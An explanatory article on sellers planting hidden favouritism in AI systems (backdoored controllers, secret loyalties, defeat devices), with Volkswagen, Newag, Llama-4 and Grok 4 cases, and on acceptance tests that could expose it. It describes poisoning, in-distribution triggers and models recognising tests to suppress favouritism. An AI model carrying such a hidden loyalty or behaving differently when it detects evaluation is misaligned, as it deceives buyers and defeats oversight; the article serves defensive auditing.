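# AI systems rigged by their own sellers: hidden favouritism and what a buyer can check

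## How a seller can rig the system it sells

Hidden favouritism in an AI system is a rule that makes the system treat one party better than others while appearing neutral when the customer tests it. The company that trains the system can deliberately build in such a rule. A programmer can also rig conventional software, but has to write the rule as an instruction, which an inspector with the source code can in principle read. An AI model learns its behaviour from data and stores it as a very large set of numbers, called weights. The model's behaviour can't be read from any single weight, so a customer can have all the weights and still not know which party the model favours.

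The seller, who is the suspect here, designs, trains and supplies the system. The buyer tests, accepts and uses the system, alone or through an auditor. The beneficiary is whoever the hidden rule favours, which may be the seller or someone else. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it kept back from training and finds that the accuracy is as promised. However, the firm knows how to turn any refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application, and the beneficiaries are the applicants who buy that knowledge.

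### Policies, backdoors and triggers

A controller is an AI system that chooses actions in a running process, such as operating traffic signals, driving a vehicle or managing an office workflow. Its policy is the trained rule that maps its observations to actions. Engineers often produce a policy by reinforcement learning. The controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that lead to a higher score, known as the reward.

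A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model and that appears only under a condition they chose, called the trigger. Typical evaluations do not cover these triggers, as *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) points out. Many experiments use conspicuous triggers. *PNAct* (2025) lists a coloured patch in an image, a red sports car in a video and a fixed sequence in a text. An in-distribution trigger instead consists of inputs that also occur in normal use. For example, the rigged traffic controller in *Stop-and-Go* (2020) reacts to sensor readings that are all plausible. A buyer who screens for strange inputs will miss this kind of trigger, even though the same screening will catch a coloured patch.

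*BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on protecting controllers, gives the two conditions that a backdoored policy meets. Write $x$ for an ordinary observation and $f(x)$ for the same observation with the trigger in it. Then, in slightly simplified notation,

$$\pi_{\text{backdoored}}(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi_{\text{clean}}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \pi_{\text{backdoored}}(\cdot \mid f(x)) \approx \pi_{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid f(x)).$$

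On ordinary observations, the rigged policy picks each action about as often as an honest policy would, so it passes the buyer's test. When the trigger appears, it does what the seller wants.

The rigged model matches the honest policy only approximately, but in practice this helps buyers little, because they rarely have the honest policy to compare against. The seller delivered one model, which the buyer can measure against a specification, and a specification normally allows a range of behaviour.

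Triggers also differ in how long they take. *BehaviorGuard* separates instant triggers, which appear in a single observation, from sequential ones, which unfold over several steps and may depend on how other agents behave. A test that shows the controller one frozen scene at a time can't contain a sequential trigger, however many scenes it uses.

### What a malicious seller can do that an outsider cannot

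Much of the research on backdoors is about outsiders who plant material where a developer will later collect it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a successful attack in which a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" gave users a way past the safety guardrails of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing malicious text in public code repositories used to train it. They also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But an outsider can't be sure that the planted text will survive the developer's filters, end up in the training set, or have the intended effect.

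A malicious seller does not have to gain access, because it already controls the training data, the model and the source code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model and its parameters. It also lists control of the source code, through which backdoors can enter, particularly when a customer hands training to a more powerful party. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI agents, between a developer who unknowingly takes in poisoned data and a provider that releases weights already containing a backdoor. In the provider's case, the backdoor may remain even after the customer trains the model further on clean data.

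In a procurement, the seller controls more than the training run. It writes the reward, and so sets the goal the controller is trained to pursue. It chooses the architecture, including which outside signals reach the model. It writes the documentation the buyer uses to decide what to test. It also ships the updates, and *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) demonstrates that backdoors can enter a controller after training, so a system that was clean at acceptance may not stay clean. The seller may also know the tests, because public tenders often print their acceptance criteria and suppliers commonly help set up the trial.

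*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) describes a threat model in which the buyer is a user who wants a policy for some task and either outsources the training or downloads a finished policy. The seller is a malicious developer who may depart from normal training in any way. The user can examine the program and would notice an odd structure, such as an explicit branch that checks for the backdoor's trigger. The paper assumes, but does not show, that she cannot find a backdoor in the weights. Wang and colleagues tested backdoored policies in four simulated two-player contests, including a race and a sumo bout, with an opponent who stands still as the trigger. The rigged players did about as well as clean ones without the trigger, but their winning rate fell by 17% to 37% when it was present.

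A few people inside the company may rig a model without the others knowing. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews meant to catch them. Engineers who work directly on training have less authority but more hands-on access. A firm can therefore sell a rigged model in good faith, with most of its staff unaware. This makes no difference to the buyer's tests, because the weights are the same whether or not the firm knew.

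### Favouritism and sabotage

The rigged players in *BACKDOORL* are designed to lose, and much of the research on backdoored controllers also measures an attack's success by how far performance drops. Such sabotage is of little use to a seller who wants to keep the customer. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) models an attacker closer to the commercial case, who releases a policy for public use and then tries to maximise his own reward function, which may or may not hurt the user's. Banerjee and Aarne similarly distinguish model sabotage, which degrades what a model can do, from model subversion, which makes the model advance the attacker's interests. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect, because performance monitoring and benchmarks pick it up. Sabotage and subversion can overlap. For example, a military drone that fails whenever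 it sees an enemy's marking is useless to its owner in those moments, and its failure serves the enemy.

An invented example shows why favouritism is hard to see. A city buys a traffic-signal controller that the seller has rigged to save one delivery fleet, 2% of all traffic, 10 seconds on every trip. If a share $p$ of vehicles each gains $g$ seconds and the total delay stays the same, each of the others loses $pg/(1-p)$ seconds. Here that is $0.02 \times 10 / 0.98$, or about 0.2 seconds per trip, compared with a mean delay of 40 seconds under an unrigged controller.

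| Vehicles | Share of trips | Mean delay, honest controller | Mean delay, rigged controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured fleet | 2% | 40.0 s | 30.0 s |
| Everyone else | 98% | 40.0 s | 40.2 s |
| All vehicles | 100% | 40.0 s | 40.0 s |

A test of average performance can't detect the favouritism, however long it runs, because the average doesn't change. The drivers who wait longer won't complain, because nobody notices an extra half a percent on a 40-second wait. The fleet's gain is still worth real money. In a city with 100,000 trips a day, the fleet's 2,000 trips save a total of 20,000 seconds, about five and a half hours of driving time daily, and the other 98,000 trips are delayed by the same total.

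The example assumes that favouring the fleet doesn't raise the mean delay overall. If the honest controller had already achieved the lowest possible mean, any favouritism would raise it, perhaps to 40.1. That increase would hardly help the city detect the favouritism, because the city doesn't know the lowest possible delay and would take 40.1 for an ordinary result. More importantly, the example assumes that the controller can tell the fleet from other traffic, directly or indirectly, since it couldn't favour the fleet otherwise. This requires some input in which the fleet differs, such as an identification code that vehicles send to the signals.

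### When a hidden rule is a defeat device

Vehicle-emissions law has a term for a component that detects a test and changes behaviour so as to pass it: a defeat device. Volkswagen's diesel software is the famous case. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, carries the term over to AI and requires three elements:

- **Discriminator.** Some property of the input occurs at a different rate in the test than in real use.
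- **Concealed swap.** The model behaves differently depending on that property, and neither the model nor its operators have declared this.
- **Gap.** The model does better in the test than in use, measured on the test's stated pass criterion. With $\varphi$ for the score on that criterion, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\varphi] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[\varphi] \geq \Delta > 0$.

Suppose the city ran its acceptance test in a simulator with only generic cars. The property "a fleet vehicle is approaching" never occurs there but holds for one vehicle in fifty on the street, so there is a discriminator. The controller gives those vehicles an earlier green light and the manual doesn't mention it, so there is also a concealed swap. Whether there is a gap depends on the pass criteria the city wrote down. If the only criterion was a mean delay of at most 40 seconds, the controller scores 40 both in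 the simulator and on the street, so the gap is zero and, strictly by Ferrara's definition, the city has not bought a defeat device. If the city also required that no operator's vehicles wait noticeably less than the rest, the same controller passes in the simulator, where all vehicles wait alike, and fails on the street, where the difference is 10.2 seconds. All three elements are then present.

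Ferrara separates the stated criterion from the intended one, meaning what the test was supposed to establish. The city wanted signals that were quick and even-handed but wrote down only "quick". The definition may be too narrow if it lets through a controller that is quick but not even-handed, but a buyer can use that narrowness to find the requirement missing from the specification.

A rigged system can also pass a test without detecting it. If the simulator had included fleet vehicles at their true share of 2%, nothing would have distinguished the test from the street. The controller would have favoured them during the test, as it does on the street, and would still have passed if judged on mean delay.

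The definition excludes openly declared rules. Ferrara's example is a safety filter that refuses a request and states why. Similarly, many cities give buses and ambulances priority at traffic signals. This treats vehicles unequally, but it isn't concealed if the system's manual describes it.

### How widely a loyalty activates, and how freely it acts

Researchers use the term "secret loyalties" for language models and the agents built on them. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) apply it to a model whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. They call the beneficiary the principal. A summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused the orientation intentionally. Ferrara's definition also covers behaviour that training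 produced by accident. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended. If that is right, it was not a secret loyalty, but a test of the model's answers would have found the same behaviour either way.

Secret loyalties vary in activation breadth and action-space breadth. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty switches on, from only a narrow trigger, such as a password, to any interaction the model identifies as an opportunity. Action-space breadth is the range of actions the model can then take, from one fixed act, such as inserting a particular vulnerability into code, to whatever would best serve the principal in the situation.

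The traffic controller reacts to only one kind of vehicle and can only change the lights. An office assistant that screens suppliers, drafts contracts and answers e-mail has far more ways to favour someone, most of which would look like ordinary judgement. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built versions of the open model Qwen-2.5, in three sizes, with narrow activation. These models behave as normal assistants except under specific conditions, when they encourage users towards extreme harmful acts in favour of a particular politician.

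A bias that shows up everywhere is easier to detect than one with a narrow trigger, because an examiner has more chances to notice it. Banerjee and Aarne regard constant political bias as the easiest form of subversion to detect, since an examiner can ask about sensitive topics repeatedly. A model that activates widely but uses its own judgement about when acting is safe would give the buyer a bias that is both broad and hard to detect. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the phrase "sophisticated secret loyalties" for roughly this kind, and judged in their report that models did not yet have the situational awareness and agency for it but might in the near future.

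### What the buyer gets to see

How much a buyer can check depends first on access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the activity inside the network while it runs. The NIST taxonomy uses these terms for what an attacker knows, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues use them for what the person looking for a backdoor can do. Only the second sense matters to a buyer, since a malicious seller already knows everything about its own model.

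What a seller can do also depends on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on the seller's machines, and the buyer sends it queries over a network. A delivered model is a file that runs on the buyer's equipment. With a hosted model, the seller sees every test query, may recognise the account it comes from, and can replace the model between the test and daily use. A similar swap can happen without any backdoor. In April 2025, as Ferrara recounts, Meta submitted a chat model labelled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second. The Llama-4 Maverick that Meta released to the public was a different model. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its submission policy as it expected, and revised the policy.

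When the seller delivers the model as a file, the buyer can record the file's checksum, a short code that changes if the file does, and use it later to confirm that the model in use is the one that passed testing. The buyer can also run as many tests as it likes without the seller watching.

However, taking delivery of a system does not always give the buyer white-box access. The city's controller might arrive in a sealed roadside cabinet with its weights encrypted, so the city would own the machine but see only detector readings going in and signal changes coming out. The seller of a hosted model can let an auditor read the weights, but the auditor then has to establish that those weights are the ones answering the customer's queries.

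## Judging whether a seller has motive and means

Before running any test, a buyer can ask who would gain from a hidden rule, who could build it in unnoticed, and what they would lose if it were discovered. The answers can't establish whether a particular model is rigged, but they help the buyer decide which possible beneficiaries to test for, since it can't test for all of them. For example, a city has good reason to check whether its traffic signals favour a delivery fleet that belongs to the seller's parent company, but no reason to check whether they favour red cars.

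The best evidence on how a company ends up rigging its product comes from ordinary engineering, because in one case prosecutors obtained the internal e-mails and the company admitted the facts.

### Why and how Volkswagen rigged its cars

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in a US federal court in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. In the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, it accepted as true a long statement of facts about its diesel cars.

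Volkswagen's motive for cheating on emissions tests was to sell diesel cars in the United States, an important strategic goal for the company. Stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take effect in 2007, and the supervisors of engine development realised they couldn't design a diesel engine that both met the limits and attracted enough customers, so their engineers wrote software to get past the test. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, did the same with a larger engine for a more mundane reason. Its cars cleaned their exhaust with a urea solution, and Audi could fit a smaller tank, keep the boot large and let owners drive further between services by injecting less of it on the road.

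The engineers could do this because regulators published the pattern of speeds used in the official test. When the software recognised the pattern, the car ran in a mode that met the limits. On the road it used much weaker emission controls and sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

To get a car approved, a manufacturer had to submit test results, a description of every device that adjusts the emission controls in response to speed, temperature or other conditions, and a justification for each device. Volkswagen's staff described their technology to the regulators in detail but left out this one function. The car met the limits in the test, and nothing in the application revealed the omission. The federal Environmental Protection Agency and California's Air Resources Board relied on what Volkswagen told them and issued the certificates.

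Many of a seller's staff may well know about a hidden rule, and some may object to it, without any customer hearing of it. Employees of Volkswagen and of an outside engineering firm that it half owned worked on the software, and the original idea came from Audi. Several engineers objected, and in the autumn of 2006 some of them went to the head of engine development, who decided in November to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. Engineers disagreed over the project again in 2007 and raised concerns about an extension of the software around 2013. No employee revealed the software to US regulators until August 2015, almost nine years after the November 2006 decision.

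In about 2012, part failures in cars on the road also nearly exposed the software. The engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode, which put more stress on the exhaust system. They explained this to two supervisors, who each told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. The engineers then refined the test detection by adding the angle of the steering wheel, since nobody turns the wheel on a test stand. Volkswagen installed the new version in customers' cars as a software update during maintenance and said that it improved the vehicles. An update to an AI system can likewise extend a hidden rule under a harmless description, and a fault nobody can explain is worth investigating.

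### What the road tests established

In a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Two of the three vehicles they tested, both Volkswagen models, emitted up to about 40 times the limit that applied in the official test. The researchers needed a quantity they could measure themselves, a published limit, and conditions that the official test didn't cover, but not the source code or any help from the manufacturer.

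Their measurements showed a discrepancy but not its cause, and the regulators needed another 17 months to get Volkswagen to reveal it. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and set up a task force to deal with questions. As California's regulator asked increasingly specific questions and ran further tests, Volkswagen's staff blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered software and hardware fixes. The regulators then threatened to withhold approval of the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, against supervisors' instructions, a Volkswagen employee told the regulator that some cars treated their emissions differently on the test stand and on the road. The company admitted to a defeat device two weeks later.

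In January 2015 California's regulator said it wouldn't approve Audi's new models with the larger engine until the company confirmed that they didn't have the same problem. Audi employees gave that assurance on 24 March, and the regulator approved the cars the next day. When the federal agency accused Volkswagen over the same engine in November, the company publicly denied installing any forbidden software. Seventeen days later Audi's representatives admitted to three undisclosed devices and conceded that one of them met the legal definition of a defeat device.

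A seller's answer is poor evidence when the buyer cannot check it, but it is still worth getting in writing. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to offences that involved false statements to regulators and customs officials, and prosecutors could not have brought those charges if nobody had required the company to state anything.

### The dispute over Newag's trains

Another case concerns favouritism more directly, though the manufacturer denies it. Some Impuls trains, made by the Polish company Newag, stopped working, often after maintenance by independent workshops. One of those workshops, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), hired the security research group Dragon Sector, who copied the software from the trains' controllers and decompiled it, translating it back into a form that people can read. Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that their analysis indicated someone had deliberately programmed the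 trains to lock up under certain conditions. Poland's Computer Emergency Response Team considered the findings trustworthy.

The conditions differed from train to train. Some trains checked whether their GPS position was within certain areas, including the sites of independent workshops. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Afera z pociągami Impuls. Prokuratura początkowo zbagatelizowała sprawę* (2023), in one version the train could not start after spending at least ten days at one of these workshops. Another train locked itself on 21 November and 21 December every year and unlocked on the first day of the following month. An independent workshop had planned to service that train in November 2021.

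If the researchers are right, the likely beneficiary was the manufacturer's own repair business, since operators whose trains fail at every other workshop will go back to the manufacturer. The triggers were also in-distribution, because a date, a location and a long stay in a workshop are all normal for a train. An acceptance test would be very unlikely to meet these conditions, because buyers don't park a new train at a competitor's workshop for ten days before accepting it.

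The operators had a clue that required no access to the software. Piotr Wakuła, a director at the regional operator Koleje Mazowieckie, told a parliamentary meeting that his company ran 23 types of vehicle and had seen this problem only with these trains. A buyer who uses several suppliers can make the same comparison. The buyer can't use it to distinguish a hidden rule from an ordinary design fault, but can use it to decide which supplier's product to investigate.

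Newag has instead suggested that competitors may have tampered with the software. SPS does have a motive to discredit Newag, because the two compete for maintenance work. However, Newag stated in its own copyright suit that Dragon Sector installed no modified software. The researchers had unlocked trains by changing stored settings and left the program itself alone, because a new version would have required recertifying the trains. For the same reason, they didn't repair the train that locked by date.

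The concession that Dragon Sector changed no software helps Newag on another point. The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors in it, and Newag argues that the researchers corrected none. But the concession also makes it very hard to argue that Dragon Sector planted the locks. Someone else could have altered the software earlier, though they would have needed access to trains belonging to several operators.

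Woźniak adds that Newag wrote that the researchers must have known they were infringing copyright, because the trains displayed warnings. The warnings come from the driver's display, a separate system from the controllers, and apparently appeared when a train moved after standing still for more than 21 days. The researchers had found the same 21-day limit among the conditions for a lock. Newag's spokesperson said the company didn't know what triggered the warnings because it hadn't written them. Whoever did write them probably knew about the lock, or worked from the same specification as the person who programmed it.

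Newag (2025) maintains that its software has never contained anything designed to make its products age prematurely. It also commissioned an audit that, by the company's own account, did not confirm any hidden locks (Super Biznes, *Newag chce uchylenia immunitetu posłanki Matysiak! W tle afera z pociągami Impuls*). An audit that the suspect commissions and summarises is weak evidence unless outsiders can see which versions of the software the auditor examined. The versions matter a great deal here because different trains locked under different conditions, so finding no lock in one train's software is little evidence that another train's software has none.

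Poland's Internal Security Agency reported suspected fraud and suspected damage to important computer data to prosecutors in October 2023, and the regional prosecutor's office in Kraków took over the case that December. Newag has sued SPS and individual members of Dragon Sector, who had examined its trains. In March 2026 it was seeking more than 6.4 million zloty in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk for harm to its reputation and related claims, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). Newag has also asked the Polish parliament to lift the immunity of Paulina Matysiak, a member who had raised the matter there, so that it can sue her too.

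The lawsuits should worry buyers whichever side is right about the locks. An outside expert hired to examine the inside of a system may be sued for damages, and good experts will refuse the work if the contract doesn't protect them.

### AI systems that favoured their makers without proven intent

Much less is known about the AI cases, and intent is harder to establish. When Meta submitted its experimental Llama 4 variant to LMArena, it stood to gain from a high rank on a leaderboard that developers and customers read, and it could choose which model to submit. Unlike Volkswagen, Meta did not hide the difference completely, since the label included the word "Experimental", but readers of the rankings could still easily have thought the result was for the public model.

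LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons behind the result, so outsiders could read the answers voters had preferred and judge what the variant did differently. A buyer who keeps every input and output from an acceptance test can make the same kind of comparison later if the system in use starts to look different from the one it tested. Ferrara counts the episode as a defeat device, but that doesn't establish whether Meta meant to mislead anyone.

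Grok 4, the xAI model that consulted Elon Musk's views, may have done so without anyone at xAI having a motive. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports xAI's explanation that the behaviour emerged from information the model had about who made it. Training had somehow connected this information with how to answer a political question. If that explanation is correct, the same could happen with any model whose training data contains information about its maker, which probably includes most large language models. A buyer should therefore test how a model treats its seller and the seller's owners, even if the buyer has every reason to trust them.

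Neither case is a confirmed sale of a model with deliberate hidden favouritism. Lamerton and Roger deliberately trained models to favour a politician, but these were research models. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites such proofs of concept as evidence that people can already train secret loyalties into openly available models. These experiments show that the means exist, but not whether any seller has used them.

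A lack of confirmed sales of rigged AI systems would be weak reassurance. Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 rigged vehicles in the United States, starting with the 2009 models. Nobody published the discrepancy in their emissions until 2014, even though there was a legal limit, official tests and equipment that could measure the pollutant directly. No comparable limit exists for how often an office assistant may recommend its maker's products, and few customers would know what rate to expect from an unbiased one.

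### What discovery would cost, and whom

A seller who thinks only about money will compare the gain from rigging with the expected loss. If $G$ is the gain, $C$ the cost of being found out and $q$ the seller's estimate of the chance of that happening, rigging pays when

$$G > qC, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q < \frac{G}{C}.$$

Volkswagen agreed to pay 4.3 billion dollars in criminal and civil penalties, or about 7,300 dollars for each rigged vehicle (US Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*). Compensation for owners and a fund to offset the pollution came to another 11 billion or so. The Los Angeles Times (2017) put the total at about 21 billion dollars at the time of the plea, or roughly 36,000 dollars per vehicle. If the company gained 2,000 dollars on each vehicle (an invented figure), rigging would have paid only if the chance of discovery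 was below about 6%.

Volkswagen rigged the cars anyway. Its supervisors may have thought discovery was less likely than that, or may never have done the calculation. The calculation also leaves out the difference between the company, which would pay the penalty, and the supervisors, who made the decisions. The head of engine development who approved the software in November 2006 left that post in April 2007. His successor approved it again in October 2007 and left in 2011. A third supervisor, who had authorised engineers to use it in 2006, left his post in 2012. All three had left those jobs before the road test results were published. A large penalty for the firm may do little to deter a manager who expects to leave before anyone discovers the fraud.

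The risk of prison might deter such managers more. US prosecutors indicted six Volkswagen executives and employees, but only after the scheme had run for years.

A seller that would lose a lot of money if caught can also end up hiding the rule for longer. At Volkswagen, the threat of a large fine might have prevented the first decision in 2006, but by 2014 it was a reason to keep lying. In April 2014, members of the company's task force gave a supervisor an estimate of what Volkswagen might have to pay if regulators found the software, including fines for every vehicle. The supervisors kept the secret for another 16 months, while the company kept selling the cars and adding to the number it might be fined for.

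An AI seller may face a much smaller loss. The immediate consequence Ferrara recorded for Meta was a revision of the leaderboard's rules. The gain may also be larger than one buyer can see. In the traffic example, the favoured fleet saved about five and a half hours of driving a day. At 40 dollars an hour, also an invented figure, that is about 80,000 dollars a year, hardly enough for a seller to risk a city contract. If the seller supplies the same controller to 50 cities with similar traffic, the saving is about 4 million dollars a year. The buyer therefore has to ask about the seller's other customers as well as its own contract.

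The seller's profits and losses are also the wrong measure of motive for some beneficiaries. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists nation states and executives at AI companies among the possible principals. A government that wanted influence over another country's ministries might accept the seller's commercial ruin. So might an employee who inserts a rule on behalf of an outsider, because the employee collects the gain and the company bears most of the loss. A buyer of a traffic controller can probably give such cases low priority. But a seller's good commercial reputation offers little protection against them when the model will draft military assessments or review code for a national laboratory.

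Buyers can raise the chance that rigging is discovered by telling the seller that they will run tests and keeping the content secret beforehand. This is cheap, and it works on any seller who cares about being caught, even if the buyer has misjudged the seller's motives.

### Questions to put to the seller

A dishonest seller will give false answers, as Audi did in March 2015. The buyer should therefore get each answer in writing and, wherever possible, ask for one that the buyer can check.

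- Which requirement was hardest to meet, and what did you give up to meet it? Volkswagen's engineers couldn't reconcile the emission limits with a car that would sell. If a seller claims to have met a demanding requirement at no cost in price, speed or accuracy, the buyer should measure that requirement under conditions of its own choosing.

- Which businesses do you, your owners and your largest customers run that this system's decisions could affect? In the Newag dispute the relevant business was maintenance, which an operator might not have thought of while buying trains. The answer gives the buyer a list of parties to include in its tests.

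- Who wrote and trained each part, and who can change it without a second person's approval? Volkswagen used an outside engineering firm, and Newag's spokesperson said that the company hadn't written the warnings on its own trains. A seller who can't name the author of a component can't vouch for it either.

- Which inputs and stored values can change how the system behaves, including dates, locations and counters? Volkswagen left one device out of an otherwise detailed application. The buyer can compare the seller's list with the signals that actually reach the system, and ask about any that are missing.

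- Is the model we test the same file that we will use, and the same one your other customers get? LMArena's readers had reason to ask this about Llama 4. For a delivered model, the buyer can check the first half of the answer with a checksum.

- How does the model respond when the subject is your company, its owners or its competitors? xAI described Grok 4's behaviour as unintended, so a seller may honestly not know. The buyer should ask to see results of tests on this point, and run its own if the seller has none.

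- What does each update change, and can we test it before it goes live? Volkswagen used a maintenance update to improve its defeat device. If the seller insists on installing updates without notice, the acceptance test applies only to the first version.

- May we hire anyone we like to examine the system, and may they publish what they find? Newag's suits show why the buyer needs this permission before a dispute begins. A seller may reasonably ask for time to fix security holes before publication, but a refusal to allow any outside examination should count against it.

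- Where can an employee take an objection if management rejects it? Volkswagen's engineers raised theirs with the managers who then approved the software. The buyer can ask for a contact outside the seller's management, and can offer to receive such reports itself.

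## Designing acceptance tests that could expose favouritism

After listing the parties a hidden rule might favour, a buyer has to decide which scenes to run and how many. The simplest method is to run the system on scenes picked at random from normal use and look for anything odd.

### How far random testing goes

Suppose the trigger appears in a share $p$ of test runs. The chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. The buyer has a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once when that number falls to 0.05, so it needs

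$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Trigger appears in | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | 299 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 run in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

In a simulator that takes one second per scene, 2,995 runs take 50 minutes and 3 million take about five weeks, or less with more machines. Whether to spend five weeks testing for such a rare trigger depends on how much harm it could do in the system being tested. In a city with 100,000 trips a day, a trigger that appears once in a million trips would save one driver 10 seconds every ten days. An office assistant that screens bids could do far more damage with a single biased decision that awarded a large contract.

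The formula assumes that the trigger can appear in the test. In a simulator with only generic cars, $p$ is zero for a rule that favours a delivery fleet, so no number of runs will expose it.

It also assumes that the tester can recognise a favoured decision. In the traffic example, the fleet makes 2% of all trips, so 149 random trips have a 95% chance of including at least one fleet trip. But in the log, the tester would see only a vehicle that waited 30 seconds instead of 40, among many others that waited 30 seconds for ordinary reasons. If the tester recognises only a share $r$ of favoured decisions, $p$ in the formula becomes $pr$. For a trigger that appears once in 1,000 runs, a tester who recognises one case in ten needs about 30,000 runs instead of 2,995. If nobody can recognise favouritism from a single case, random testing never finds it.

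### Comparing two runs of the same scene

A paired test gives the buyer a comparison for each decision. The buyer runs the same scene twice, once with a fleet vehicle approaching the lights and once with a similar vehicle from another operator, and records how much longer the second vehicle waits. These differences average zero under an honest controller and 10 seconds under the rigged one.

Single differences will still vary, because no two runs are quite alike on a real street or in a simulator that generates new traffic each time. Suppose their standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, is 30 seconds. The buyer then chooses two error rates. The significance level is the chance of accusing an honest controller, here 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a favour that exists, here 80%. For these rates the normal distribution gives the values 1.96 and 0.84, and with $\sigma$ for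 the standard deviation and $\delta$ for the favour, the number of pairs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 30^2}{10^2} \approx 71.$$

Now suppose the controller favours the fleet in only 1% of scenes, say during the evening rush in heavy rain, and the buyer tests all kinds of scenes. The average difference shrinks from 10 seconds to 0.1, while the spread stays almost the same. If the favour acts in a share $s$ of scenes, the formula becomes

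$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl(\sigma^2 + s(1-s)\delta^2\bigr)}{s^2\delta^2},$$

which for $s = 0.01$ gives about 707,000 pairs. Because $s$ is squared in the denominator, a favour that acts half as often takes about four times as many pairs to find.

Choosing the right conditions therefore matters much more than adding runs. A buyer who thinks to test rainy rush hours needs 71 pairs. A buyer who only suspects that the condition is among 100 candidates can test each one, but at 5% significance an unrigged controller would fail about five of the 100 tests by chance. Lowering the significance level to 0.05% for each condition corrects for this and raises the requirement to 169 pairs per condition, or 16,900 in all. That is still less than 3% of 707,000. The seller's written answers about inputs, dates, locations and counters are a good source of candidates, and so are the businesses the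 seller says the system could affect.

The buyer can also reduce the random variation in waits between runs. If the simulator can repeat a scene exactly, including every random number that it and the controller use, a controller that ignores the vehicle's owner will produce identical runs when only the owner is swapped. A single pair with different waits then proves that the swap affected the lights. The test only has to trigger the favour once, and if the favour acts in 1% of scenes, 299 pairs give a 95% chance of doing so. A city that can get an exactly repeatable simulator should do so before it pays for more test runs.

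The swap has to cover every feature the controller could use to recognise the fleet. If the buyer changes only the identification code, but the controller recognises the fleet by the length of its vans or their route from the depot, both runs will give the same result and the rigged controller will pass. It is safer to replace the vehicle's whole record with one from a comparable operator. However, a difference between the runs may then have an innocent cause. For example, a controller may reasonably hold a green light longer for a heavy lorry that needs more time to brake. If the runs differ, the buyer should swap one feature at a time and ask the seller to explain any that changes the result.

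The same design works for an assistant that ranks suppliers. The buyer submits identical bids with the company names swapped and compares the scores. These systems often give different answers to the same question, so the spread is rarely zero and the buyer needs the formula for ordinary pairs.

### How a system can recognise a test

These numbers apply only if the system behaves the same way during the test as it does in use. A simulator may have detectors that never fail, traffic that arrives too evenly, or a clock that always starts at midnight on 1 January. A seller could train a controller to suppress its favouritism whenever it detects such signs, much as Volkswagen's software detected the emissions test.

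Language models can often tell tests from real use even without such training. Ferrara's paper cites a 2025 experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at this, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six open-weight models it examined distinguish internally between evaluation and deployment. The title of *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) indicates that larger models rely less on a question's format and more on its context, so removing multiple-choice layouts and other obvious signs of a test will help less with a large model than with a small one.

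Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that stating that they are being tested has little effect on how reasoning models behave. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) identifies at least three weakly related kinds of awareness in a study of 37 open models. A seller who reports a low score on one measure of awareness has therefore shown little about the other kinds.

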